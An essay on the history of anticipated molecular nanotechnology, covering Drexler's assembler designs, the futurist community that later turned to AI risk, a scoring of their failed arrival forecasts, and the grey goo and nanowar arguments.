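# Anticipated Nanotechnology and the Early Existential-Risk Community's Turn to AI

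## What did these futurists expect, and who were they?

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed technology for building objects by using molecule-sized machines to place atoms or molecules. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler began working on the idea as a student in the 1970s and introduced it to the general public in 1986 with his book *Engines of Creation*. Over the next two decades it attracted a small following of engineers, programmers, writers and a few philosophers, mostly in the United States. Many expected the technology to arrive within their working lives. They hoped it would end disease, ageing and scarcity, and some feared it would end humanity. Nobody has built it. Several of these people, and one of the organisations they founded, later worked mainly on the risks of artificial intelligence.

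### How the machine would work

Drexler started from biology. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins amino acids in the order specified by a strand of RNA. So a programmable machine of molecular size already exists, but it can only make protein, which stops working when heated or dried. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, an anniversary edition of the 1986 text, Drexler (2006) proposed overcoming this limit in stages. Engineers would learn to design proteins that fold predictably, make simple machines out of them, and use those machines to build others from tougher materials such as ceramic or diamond. The tougher machine is the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that would position reactive molecules to build things, including copies of itself.

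Drexler pictured it as a box of about a million atoms with a stubby arm on top, a hundred atoms long. Behind the box sits a reader for a molecular "tape", a chain whose bumps encode instructions as the holes in a punched paper tape do. In front sits the unfinished object, the workpiece. The cycle goes like this:

1. A conveyor brings in a reactive fragment, a few atoms that will readily bond to something, and the arm takes hold of it.
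2. The reader turns the next stretch of tape into arm motions, which carry the fragment to one chosen spot on the workpiece.
3. The arm presses the fragment against that spot, and the two bond on contact.
4. The arm draws back, and the cycle repeats with the next fragment.

Making a chemical bond by mechanically pushing molecules into position is called mechanosynthesis. Ordinary chemists cannot do this. They mix molecules in a liquid, where the molecules tumble about and react wherever they happen to meet. If a large molecule has a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface, a chemist can seldom replace one particular atom, but an arm that controls position could.

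Drexler thought placing a million molecules a second was a reasonable goal. Fast enzymes already process almost that many. An arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm can swing back and forth about fifty million times as often, so a million strokes a second would be slow for it.

The economics follow from machines copying themselves. Such a machine would need several arms, a tape reader, some chemical processing and a simple computer. Drexler estimated the total at under 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, one copy would take 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes. Because the copies would also make copies, their number would double every 1,000 seconds and pass 68 billion in ten hours, compared with thirty-six copies if only the first machine made them. In less than a day they would weigh a ton, if the chemicals lasted. Someone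 could then load a new tape, and the machines would make a ton of something else about as fast.

In this picture, the factory builds itself and needs almost no labour, so raw materials are the main cost. In the 2006 letter, Drexler assumed a typical industrial feedstock price of a dollar per kilogram and calculated that a laptop with a billion processors would cost about a dime.

Drexler estimated the copying time conservatively, rounding the atom count up and ignoring the work that the extra arms would do. But his argument depends on an arm making a million placements a second, nearly all of them in the right place, and no one could measure that because no such arm existed.

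Drexler soon changed the design. In *Nanosystems*, a 1992 technical book that grew out of a class at Stanford, the assemblers no longer float in a vat. They are fixed inside a desktop-sized nanofactory that makes finished products, including more nanofactories. Drexler now regarded tiny free-roaming replicators as needless complexity. According to *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 review by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, the capabilities he claimed in *Nanosystems* still included doubling the capital stock in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours), as well as assembling a one-kilogram object in the same time. The later, more cautious name for the goal is atomically precise manufacturing, and Drexler told GiveWell that it does not include a universal assembler able to make any possible object.

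### Two technologies with one name

Most of what is now called nanotechnology has nothing to do with assemblers. Keiper (2003), in *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, traces the word to Norio Taniguchi of the Tokyo University of Science, who suggested it in the 1970s for work precise to about one nanometre, a billionth of a metre. Drexler used it in 1986 for molecular machinery. Then researchers who already studied thin coatings, small particles and large molecules found that interest in their work multiplied when they also used the word. In 2001 the US government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative, which defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres.

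That covers a great deal. By 2003, Keiper reported, the products on sale included sunscreens, stain-repellent clothing and tennis equipment, and a National Science Foundation official had told Congress that photography counted as nanotechnology. Drexler complained that if waterproof fabric coatings were nanotechnology, the term had become "almost meaningless", and he began saying "molecular nanotechnology" and "molecular manufacturing" instead.

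Because of this split, a boom in nanoscale science did not mean that assemblers were close. GiveWell's reviewers noted that the 2015 federal budget included more than $1.5 billion for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, but they found no focused programme on atomically precise manufacturing. The Foresight Institute, the main charity promoting Drexler's version, had revenue of $814,135 in 2013.

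By Drexler's account, molecular manufacturing became taboo in American research policy for about a decade. He credits two events with weakening the taboo. The first was a 2003 exchange of open letters with Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist at Rice University who held that assemblers were impossible. The second was a 2006 report in which a National Research Council committee examined the calculations in *Nanosystems*. Drexler is a party to the dispute, and Smalley's objections were about chemistry. Smalley had begun as an admirer. In Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*, the science writer Ed Regis quotes him describing himself as "a fan" who handed out Drexler's books to the governors of Rice.

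### The people and their organisations

Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare the public for nanotechnology. Its first nanotechnology conference met in Palo Alto in October 1989, days after the Loma Prieta earthquake forced it out of Stanford. The Foresight Institute's in-house history, *1989*, reports that 150 people attended by invitation, including researchers from IBM, DuPont and Bell Labs. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle spoke there on how to control self-replicating systems. The attendees were a respectable scientific crowd, and most came for protein design, microscopy or electronics. In 2005, according to the encyclopedia entry *Foresight Institute*, the organisation renamed itself the Foresight Nanotech Institute and narrowed its mission to match.

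The Extropians were a looser and stranger group. They were libertarian transhumanists, people who wanted to use technology to outgrow the limits of human biology, and most of them met only by email. Their leading figure was the philosopher Max More, president of the Extropy Institute. In *Re: Nextropians*, a 1999 message to the mailing list, More dated the list's start to 1991 or 1992. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* counts about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors in the archive, and names Drexler, the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, among the list's notable members. A cover story in The Observer (1995) described the movement's mix of nanotechnology, cryonics, Ayn Rand, comic books and a special handshake. Bostrom later did most to bring the term "existential risk" into use, meaning a risk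 of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

Jim Von Ehr, who had made a fortune by selling a desktop-publishing company, founded Zyvex in Texas in 1997 to try to build a molecular assembler. In *From Lab to Market*, Von Ehr (2017) calls it the "first molecular nanotech company" and claims to have spent more personal money on the field than anyone. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces an outline of an assembler that was on the company's website between 1997 and 1999. Software would break a computer-drawn object down into simple building blocks and an order of assembly, and a control computer would then drive a huge array of tiny manipulators to put the blocks together. The products Zyvex sold were laboratory manipulators and high-performance materials.

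In November 1996, when he was seventeen, Yudkowsky wrote to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine that material plenty mattered less than the "far more powerful intelligence enhancement technologies" (Yudkowsky 1996, *Nanotechnology*). The same idea was behind the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which he founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. These writers used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence greater than human. Yudkowsky proposed to reach it with a seed AI, a program that starts out less able than a person and improves its own design until it surpasses people. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the founding mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant benevolent towards humans. The institute took its present name, the Machine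 Intelligence Research Institute, in 2013.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology arrived last. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder started it in December 2002 to study the uses and misuses of molecular nanotechnology. In its founding press release (Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, 2003), Treder traced the whole vision back to *Engines of Creation*.

These bodies drew on one small pool of people. Treder (2003), in *CRN Forms Board of Advisors*, announced on the Extropians list that Drexler had joined the center's advisers, and signed the message as a director of the World Transhumanist Association and a member of the Extropy Institute's executive advisory team. Yudkowsky posted his first full plan for reaching the Singularity to the same list on New Year's Day 2000, and that May he rushed out a paper on AI design in time for a Foresight gathering. Robert Freitas, the leading writer on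 medical nanorobots, worked at Zyvex. When *Scientific American* ran a sceptical article in 2001, Drexler, Peterson, Merkle and Freitas all signed the reply, which Zyvex Labs recommended to readers over the magazine. The agreement between Foresight, Zyvex and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology about what was coming was therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between three unconnected groups would have been, because their members had mostly read the same book and talked to its author.

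The circle was still active in January 2026, when More, Yudkowsky and two other list veterans, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, met online to argue about AI. Mindplex's review, *An extropian festival* (2026), describes them as debating the same issues as twenty-five years earlier.

### Why it appealed to cryonicists and space enthusiasts

Drexler came to molecular machines from space industry, the subject of his graduate work at MIT, while following molecular biology on the side. *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines* (Drexler 1985), presented at a life-extension meeting at Lake Tahoe in May 1985, describes the talk he had been giving to space audiences. He told them that under NASA's plans, civilisation would barely have a toehold in space by the middle of the next century. But assemblers could build rocket engines from a diamond-fibre composite with tens of times the strength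 of metal for the same weight, which would greatly shorten that timetable.

Molecular machinery appealed more directly to people who hoped to escape ageing. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them, but freezing badly damages cells, and nobody knew how to repair them. Drexler calculated that molecular machinery could fit roughly a million microprocessors into the volume of one human cell. A repair machine could therefore carry its own computer, identify the damaged molecules and put them back in order. Drexler had once dismissed cryonicists as "probably a bunch of crazies", but the idea of molecular machines changed his mind.

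He also told the Lake Tahoe audience that asking people outright whether they wanted to avoid death met with resistance, so it was better to interest them in nanotechnology and let them reach life extension by themselves. This had worked on members of his study group at MIT, who became "intellectually convinced immortalists, as a side effect". He advised cryonicists to wait and then recruit the people converted this way.

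Keiper, a critic of the transhumanists, compared the result to a religion, with the assembler's arrival as Judgment Day and cryonics as the afterlife. The comparison is unkind and doesn't refute the engineering, but there is some truth in it. People who hope a technology will rescue them have a strong reason to want it soon, and a fair share of those who later forecast when it would arrive were in that position.

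### Dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation*; Drexler and Peterson found the Foresight Institute |
| October 1989 | Foresight holds its first nanotechnology conference |
| 1991 or 1992 | The Extropians mailing list starts |
| 1992 | Drexler testifies to a US Senate subcommittee in June; *Nanosystems* comes out |
| 1997 | Von Ehr founds Zyvex |
| 1 January 2000 | Yudkowsky posts "The Plan to Singularity" |
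| 27 July 2000 | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute |
| 2001 | The US government launches the National Nanotechnology Initiative |
| December 2002 | Phoenix and Treder found the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology |
| December 2003 | *Chemical & Engineering News* prints the Drexler–Smalley exchange |
| 2005 | Foresight becomes the Foresight Nanotech Institute |
| 2006 | A National Research Council committee reports on molecular manufacturing |
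| January 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| June 2015 | GiveWell publishes its review of the risks from atomically precise manufacturing |

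## When did they say it would arrive, and how sure were they?

The people who took assemblers seriously mostly expected them between 2005 and 2020. Some gave a single year, others a range, and a few said how sure they were. By December 2026 most of these dates had passed, and nobody had built an assembler.

### Drexler's dates

Drexler disliked giving dates. When he testified to a Senate subcommittee in June 1992, Senator Al Gore asked him what advances to expect by 2010 if molecular nanotechnology got the kind of public and private support that biotechnology had received for ten years. Drexler replied that this was one of the hardest questions to answer in his field. He could calculate how molecular machinery would behave, but not how fast a research programme would get through a series of challenges. He then gave his usual answer, that fifteen years "would not be surprising" for major,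 large-scale applications.

That works out at 2007, but it's hard to treat this as a firm prediction. Gore's question assumed support on the scale of biotechnology, which never came, and "would not be surprising" is much weaker than "I expect".

Drexler's other dates are also loose. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, a later forum post that asks what went wrong, reads *Engines of Creation* as predicting assemblers within thirty years, so by 2016. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed the book soon after it came out and agreed with Drexler's estimate, which he took to be "under fifty years". The two limits are twenty years apart, though both come from sympathetic readers.

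In 1993 *Wired* magazine printed a more definite statement, which Elon University keeps in a database of old predictions. Drexler wrote that trends in miniaturisation pointed to "remarkable results around 2015", with devices shrinking to molecular size and a million supercomputers fitting in a pocket. He gave *Wired* the same date in 1995. By 1999 Yudkowsky believed that Drexler's rough figure was 2013. To his credit, Drexler barely changed his date for more than a decade, though the prediction proved wrong.

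### What would have counted as arrival?

The double meaning of "nanotechnology" also makes the dates less clear. Smalley was still on friendly terms with the field in 1997, when he gave the keynote at Foresight's conference in Palo Alto. Pescovitz interviewed him there for the *Los Angeles Times* article *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. Smalley defined nanotechnology as "building stuff that does stuff" on the nanometre scale. He was most intrigued by electronic circuits with every atom in place, and his talk that day was about making wire from carbon tubes.

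Asked how long the field would take to get going, Smalley said there was "no sensible way of telling right now" and that success would look very far away until one morning it was in the newspaper. In the same interview he argued that the universal assembler faced a problem its enthusiasts might not appreciate. Any early date he gave could therefore have referred to a very good wire rather than an assembler.

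The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used "nanotechnology" in an even wider sense. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per decade in each linear dimension, so most of it would be "nanotechnology" by the 2020s. At that rate, a part one micrometre across in 2003 would be about 32 nanometres across in 2023. A part that size would meet the US government's definition of nanotechnology, and it could be made without an arm that places single molecules.

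Scientific American's *Nanotechnology's Future* predicts "molecular nanosystems" after 2015–2020. It uses the term for networks of molecules that act as devices, much as proteins do inside a cell, rather than for Drexler's technology, though the dates roughly match his schedule.

The fair test of these forecasts is whether an assembler or a nanofactory arrived, since that is what the futurists hoped for and feared. Yudkowsky and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology both clearly meant this. Under a looser test, a forecaster could claim a hit because chips got smaller or because chemists built a molecular motor.

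### Yudkowsky's curve

Yudkowsky's forecast is the most useful to score because he put probabilities on it. He had been less precise in a January 1999 mailing-list message, where he called nanotechnology a wild card that "could stay unplayed or enter the game at any time".

Yudkowsky was far more definite in an essay he last updated in 1999, when he was about twenty. He guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He recalled a graph of the smallest amount of material that people could manipulate, which reached single atoms in about 2035, but he set it aside because it predated the scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that IBM researchers had used to spell out their company's name in xenon atoms. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes the essay at length as an example of a weak track record. Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance,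 admits that a fuller survey of Yudkowsky's predictions would look better.

A few months later, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) was more careful. He gave dates in "CRNS time" ("Current Rate No Singularity"), meaning the date a technology would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and none of the other revolutionary technologies came first. He used these dates to identify deadlines. He put his own AI project at 2020 on this measure, and it would have to be sped up to arrive before nanotechnology.

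He started from Drexler's date of 2015, interpolated between the guesses of other experts, and adjusted for news since 1995. He estimated a 95% chance that nanotechnology would come between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance that it would come between 2007 and 2015, and an even chance that it would come by 2012. In the same paragraph, he moved the midpoint to "2010, or earlier" because of reported breakthroughs and announcements of large investments. Elsewhere in the document he wrote that the deadline increasingly looked like 2005, and that he would be overjoyed to have until 2020.

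The 95% range left 5% for everything outside it. If he meant to split that evenly between before 2002 and after 2020, each got 2.5%. If he thought an arrival before 2002 was next to impossible, "after 2020" got nearly the whole 5%. A common way to score a forecast is in bits of surprise, the base-2 logarithm of one divided by the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. One bit is as surprising as a coin landing heads, and two bits as two heads in a row.

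- At 5%, the outcome carried log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits.
- At 2.5%, it carried log₂(1/0.025), or about 5.3 bits.

By Yudkowsky's own numbers, what happened was about as surprising as tossing four or five heads in a row. To someone who had given "after 2020" an even chance, ten to twenty times the probability he gave it, it would have been as surprising as tossing one head.

That score is bad but not damning, since a well-calibrated person who gives twenty such ranges should expect about one miss. But these figures only count the years to 2020, and six more have passed. A bell curve fitted to the upper half of his forecast gives well under one chance in a thousand of still having no assembler at the end of 2026. That estimate deserves little weight, though, because few people think carefully about the far end of a forecast.

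The curve's shape seems a more serious fault than its width. The 95% range extends ten years before 2012 but only eight years after it, whereas technology projects usually err in the other direction, because they can slip by decades but can't arrive before today. The small probability left for dates after 2020 also had to cover the possibility that nobody could ever build an assembler, a problem Smalley had publicly raised in 1997. Averaging guesses from people who expect a technology gives a reasonable idea of when they expect it, but it leaves out the people who think it won't come.

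Yudkowsky had assumed that no superhuman AI, nanocomputer or enhanced human would speed up progress. None had by 2020, so that condition held and the forecast failed on its own terms. His assumption about the "current rate" is less clear-cut, since someone could argue that progress slowed after 2000. But Yudkowsky thought it was speeding up, and that was his reason for moving the date earlier.

### The date that kept its distance

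The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology expressed its confidence in words. In 2003 Phoenix, its research director, had "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would come within three decades and thought it might take as little as ten years, according to Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003). The center's standard forecast covered a narrower range of dates. In *Turn on the Nanotech High Beams*, Treder (2005) wrote that the technology might be a reality by 2010, likely would be by 2015, and "almost certainly" would be by 2020. The center was still defending these dates later, claiming "solid grounds" for them, according to *Predicting the Future*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a transhumanist think tank.

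In February 2008, *CRN at Five Years Old* (Treder, 2008) reviewed the center's first five years and set the old dates beside new ones.

| | First statement (2003) | Years away in 2003 | Revised statement (2008) | Years away in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Might arrive | by 2010 | 7 | by 2010 to 2015 | 2 to 7 |
| Likely to arrive | by 2015 | 12 | by 2015 to 2020 | 7 to 12 |
| Almost certain to arrive | by 2020 | 17 | by 2020 to 2025 | 12 to 17 |

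Treder described this as a shift of "approximately five years", and it took place over about five years. Judged by the later end of each range, the nanofactory was exactly as far away in 2008 as it had been in 2003. The middle of each range had slipped by only about half as much, but a date twelve years off that slips by six months every year still takes twenty-four years to arrive.

A predicted date that gets a year later every year is a warning sign. The prediction depends on an estimate of how much work remains and how fast people are doing it, and if that estimate is right, a year of work should bring the goal about a year closer. Projects can finish early as well as late, so revisions should go in both directions. If they all go later, the forecaster is probably leaving something out and could have predicted the next revision.

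A forecast can legitimately move a little later over time, because each year without an arrival rules out the earliest dates. Yudkowsky's curve gave about a 17.5% chance of arrival before 2007. If that portion is removed and the rest is spread evenly between his stated points, the midpoint moves from 2012 to a little before 2013, so seven years without an arrival should have moved his midpoint by less than one year.

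A forecast can consistently stay the same number of years away in one case, when the technology depends on a single lucky discovery that is equally likely every year. Someone who says "about twelve years" in 2003 can then say it again in 2008, because nothing has changed. But if there is an even chance of the discovery within twelve years, there is only about a 63% chance within seventeen, and nobody would call that "almost certain". The center's closely spaced dates only make sense for a project whose remaining steps people can list and work through, and five years of what Treder called "remarkable progress" should have brought the end of such a project visibly closer.

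The center wrote "almost certainly" rather than giving a probability, so its score depends on what that phrase means. If it means 90%, the absence of nanofactories in 2020 was a surprise of 3.3 bits, and if it means 99%, 6.6 bits. The latest date in the revised version, 2025, has also passed without nanofactories.

The date mattered so much because the center had based its appeals to policymakers and the public on the need for immediate action. Treder acknowledged that without urgency its other positions might be "only of academic interest". This gave the center a strong reason to move its dates as little as possible. That doesn't mean Treder was insincere, and some of the center's own material contradicted its official forecast. Nanowerk's *Nano Tomorrows*, one of the fictional futures that the center commissioned, has static structures of billions of precisely placed atoms becoming almost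 commonplace by 2018, while the original goal of building factories at that scale is dropped. The story's prediction about factories was more accurate than the official forecast.

### What the sceptics said

Some of the most committed engineers gave vaguer dates than the campaigners. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (1997), an enthusiastic account of how to build with diamond, puts the products "a few decades away". In 2004, Freitas and Merkle thought an assembler was plausible within one to two decades. They reported that most estimates ran from one to four decades, with a minority of knowledgeable observers expecting longer. On that evidence, the range among interested people extended to 2044, much wider than Yudkowsky's or the center's, and anyone could have learned this at the time by asking around.

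Outside the circle, scientists who gave dates mostly gave late ones. When Treder toured Australia in September 2006, the country's national broadcaster asked several researchers about his desktop factories. Christine Peterson passed on their answers to Foresight's readers in *Nanotechnology desktop factories timing debated*. William Price, a professor of nanotechnology at the University of Western Sydney, said that such factories might be possible, but that technical problems would prevent them from arriving within fifteen years. Chennupati Jagadish, whose research network helped sponsor the tour, guessed thirty or forty years, if at all. Ned Seeman of New York University, who made machines out of DNA, called Treder's suggestion "wildly optimistic" because most of the basic principles had not been demonstrated, though he allowed that anything was possible in a hundred years.

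Price was right. Jagadish's dates are 2036 and 2046, so it is too early to judge them. Seeman barely committed to a date, but his reason was good, and it applies to the next fifteen years as much as to the next hundred.

Peterson took the answers as encouraging. She remembered when the most popular estimate had been "huh?", then "never", then "centuries", and joked that the estimates might be shrinking exponentially. Treder said in 2008 that mainstream opinion had similarly gone from "never" to "perhaps around 2030 or so", and that the gap with the center was closing. He named no one who held the 2030 view. I suspect the change was smaller than it looked, because a scientist who stops saying "never" has conceded that the thing may be possible, but often gives a date after that just to be polite.

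Engineers surveyed for *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, were cautious even about technologies much easier than assemblers. According to Foresight Institute's *IEEE Fellows make nanotechnology timing predictions*, about 53% thought microscale robots, roughly a thousand times larger than molecular ones, were likely to become viable, and only 26% thought molecular self-assembly was likely to become a common way to build integrated circuits. The questions covered ten to fifty years ahead, and none that Foresight listed was about assemblers. Foresight considered some of the answers too conservative but conceded that "no one is really great" at predicting when nanotechnology will arrive.

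| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Drexler | within 30 or 50 years, depending on the reader | 2016 missed, 2036 open |
| 1992 | Drexler | 15 years "would not be surprising" | missed, but loosely worded |
| 1993 | Drexler | "remarkable results around 2015" | missed for assemblers |
| 1997 | MIT Technology Review | "a few decades away" | open |
| 1999 | Yudkowsky | no later than 2010 | missed |
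| 2000 | Yudkowsky | 95% for 2002–2020, midpoint 2012, then 2010 or earlier | missed |
| 2003 | Phoenix | within 30 years, perhaps 10 | 2013 missed, 2033 open |
| 2003 | Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | likely by 2015, almost certain by 2020 | missed |
| 2004 | Freitas and Merkle | one to two decades plausible | missed |
| 2006 | Price | not within 15 years | correct |
| 2006 | Jagadish | 30 or 40 years, if at all | open |
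| 2008 | Treder | almost certain by 2020 to 2025 | missed |

Several of these mistaken forecasts relied on Drexler's work, since Yudkowsky based his curve on Drexler's date and the center worked from Drexler's picture of the technology.

### What the dates rested on

The strongest support was the argument that assemblers are physically possible. *Technology Review*'s account relies on theoretical and computer models in which the machinery breaks no known physical law. That is a reason to think the technology can exist, but it doesn't indicate when it will arrive. An example the article uses for a different purpose shows how long the delay can be. Engineers knew the basic idea of the electrical relay in the 1820s, and within a few years someone had worked out the idea of a mechanical computer that follows a stored program. Relay computers came about a century later.

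The dates came from trends in computing. Drexler's estimate of 2015 was based on miniaturisation, and *Technology Review* argued that the chip industry would have to move beyond lithography, the printing of circuits with light, within a decade or so. Chips had been shrinking at a steady, measured rate for decades, so the extrapolation was reasonable for chips. Extending it to assemblers also requires assuming that the industry's need for smaller parts would lead it to build machines that place molecules. Chipmakers could instead keep improving lithography, which doesn't require an assembler.

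Press reports then led to earlier predicted dates. Yudkowsky replaced a trend-line forecast of about 2035 with a guess of 2010, largely because of laboratory news such as the xenon letters. The news was accurate, but the IBM team had moved 35 atoms on a nickel surface cooled to four degrees above absolute zero, while an assembler would have to place millions of atoms and bond each one firmly. People who follow breakthroughs also hear very little about experiments that stall, so such news tends to shorten their forecasts whether or not the goal is getting closer.

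Nobody had measured the rate of progress towards the assembler itself, but *Technology Review* did give a measure of the distance remaining. A machine made of a billion atoms with none out of place needs an error rate below one in a billion, while a chemical synthesis that chemists consider very good gets one molecule in a hundred wrong, which is ten million times too many. Predicting a date would have required knowing how quickly that gap was closing, for instance from a yearly record of the error rate per placement or of the largest object built by mechanosynthesis. No such record existed, because hardly anyone was doing the experiments.

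The physicist Philip Moriarty tried molecular mechanosynthesis in the laboratory. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* reported that the work was going badly with diamond, the material at the centre of most designs, and somewhat better with silicon. Moriarty remained sceptical of molecular manufacturing as a general way to make things.

Two of the people most closely identified with the dates had already conceded that the timing could not be reliably predicted. Drexler told Gore in 1992 that he had no way to calculate a research programme's rate of progress. Phoenix wrote an essay on how long assemblers would take to develop, and its main point, according to Foresight Institute's *Ten-Year Assembler Timeline and Weather Forecast*, was that "it's impossible to give a sensible timeline".

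## Why did they think it could end the world?

Doubts about the date did little to reassure people who thought assemblers could kill everyone whenever they arrived. They feared an accident called grey goo, in which self-copying machines escape and consume the living world, and nanowar, a war fought with weapons made by molecular nanotechnology. Both arguments assume that someone can build assemblers, which many chemists doubted, but one could be right even if the other is wrong.

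### The accident

The worry is older than Drexler's book. Freitas and Merkle name the physicist Freeman Dyson, who lectured on self-reproducing machines in 1972, as perhaps one of the first scientists to voice it. Drexler's copying arithmetic made it vivid. The 68 billion machines he expected after ten hours would weigh only about 1.4 milligrams, assuming a billion atoms each, mostly carbon. Almost all the growth would still be to come:

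| Time since the first machine | Doublings | Total mass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | about 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours | 66 | about a ton and a half |
| 29 hours | 106 | more than all the carbon in living things |

This sum assumes that the machines never run out of supplies. Machines in a vat would stop when the chemicals ran out, so an accident could end the world only if they could also feed on the natural environment. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) quoted that warning and tried to quantify it. "Ecophagy" is his word for eating an ecosystem.

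Freitas first calculated how fast the machines could spread under ideal conditions. If they had only 70 million atoms each, copied themselves in about 100 seconds and always had raw material within reach, they would convert the biosphere into copies of themselves in a little over two hours. He then worked out what would slow them down.

Rock contains too little energy to run self-replicating nanomachines, so they would have to consume living things. The designs that existed in 2000 were up to 8% sulphur by weight, while the human body is about 0.2% sulphur. Gathering enough sulphur could make each copy take up to 41 times as long, though a better design might need less.

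Machines drifting on the wind at ten metres a second would need about a month to cover the planet from a single starting point, but about forty minutes from a million evenly spaced points. Distance would therefore slow an accident, which starts in one place, but would hardly slow an attack launched from many places.

Freitas used Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of product would give off about 100 megajoules to work out how heat would limit the speed of the goo's last doubling. If the goo warmed the Earth's surface by only 4°C, which he thought climatologists would notice immediately, the last doubling would take about twenty months. If it heated the surface to the boiling point of water, the doubling would still take around twelve days. Once the goo reached the highest temperature it could tolerate, each doubling would take about twice as long as the one before, because there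 would be twice as much to build and no way to shed heat any faster.

His own figures suggest that these times are too long. He calculated that the last doubling would give off about 5 × 10²³ joules, but estimated that burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10²³. Unless the goo had another fuel, it couldn't give off more heat than the biomass it consumed could supply. Correcting for that cuts the times to about a fifth, or roughly four months at 4°C of warming and a few days at boiling point. Four months is still much longer than Drexler's "matter of days", and Freitas thought satellites could detect the heat.

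Goo that spread slowly to stay cool would also have to outpace regrowth. Freitas estimated that plants and other living things could replace between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass each year, so goo that consumed less than that would never destroy it all.

These limits depend on the machines giving off a lot of waste heat. If they gave off a thousandth as much, the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling anything, though Freitas knew of no design that came close to that efficiency. Detection also helps only if someone can respond, and the defences he had in mind used molecular machines about as sophisticated as the goo. His reassurance therefore holds only if careful people have the technology at least as early as careless ones.

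Freitas thought the accident highly unlikely, because a machine that could digest everything alive would take a long, deliberate effort to design. The fastest bacteria copy themselves in 15 to 20 minutes, but they digest only a few kinds of food, within narrow ranges of temperature and acidity. In the near term he worried more about simple machines that ate one uniform, energy-rich material, such as tyre rubber or the tar in asphalt roads. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, told the Extropians list that he had several concerns about the paper, but thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a debate that had too often relied on generalities.

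### What Drexler gave up in 2004

In June 2004 Phoenix and Drexler published a paper called *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. They argued that useful manufacturing needs no free-living replicators.

The arms inside a nanofactory depend on chemicals and instructions from outside. The owner can still have one nanofactory build another, so the number of factories can keep doubling, which is what "exponential" refers to. But an arm that broke loose, like a lathe, could not feed or copy itself. Drexler's designs had worked this way since *Nanosystems*, but the public fear was still based on the 1986 picture.

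In his 2006 letter, Drexler blamed the fear on a misreading of *Engines of Creation*, where sensibly designed assemblers need specially prepared materials and are "useful but harmless". This is only partly fair to his readers, because he also wrote in the book that humanity could not afford "certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers".

The 2004 argument removed the most worrying part of the accident scenario, the idea that anyone pursuing cheap manufacturing would have to create the dangerous machine along the way. It didn't show that an omnivorous replicator was physically impossible. Someone could still build one on purpose, so grey goo remained possible as a weapon. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of runaway machines had drawn attention away from serious issues, including strategic competition.

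### The war

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland had already examined that competition in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for Foresight's 1997 conference. Yudkowsky called it the only "halfway sane analysis" he had seen.

Gubrud wrote that there was no race to build assemblers yet, because "no one is even close". He expected one to start when assemblers looked about five years away. Building them much sooner than everyone else would be very expensive, so the leader could hope for a few years' head start at most. He thought several rival states would most likely get the technology at about the same time.

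Weapons would then become cheap. Most countries have enough raw materials for an arsenal many times larger than any that has ever existed, and money and labour would no longer limit them. The build-up might take a day. Gubrud assumed that the basic machines could copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. Within hours they would use up the available materials, then build a second set of machines to make the weapons.

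This speed is dangerous when combined with rivalry. Each generation of copying that one side misses doubles the other's advantage. Starting an hour late means missing four generations and being outnumbered sixteen to one, and starting two hours late means being outnumbered 256 to one. But the lead would soon disappear, because the first side would run out of materials and the other would catch up an hour or two later. A government that was sixteen times stronger than its enemy would know it had to attack almost immediately or lose the advantage. Its enemy would know this too, and would have a strong reason to start building first, in secret.

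Gubrud expected the arms race to be just as unstable once both sides had built all they could. Huge numbers of small weapons would mix in the oceans and in orbit, and whichever side struck everywhere at once would gain an advantage. Swarms of tiny sensors would also find missile submarines, which help keep the nuclear peace because they are hard to detect, so neither side can be sure of destroying the other's ability to retaliate.

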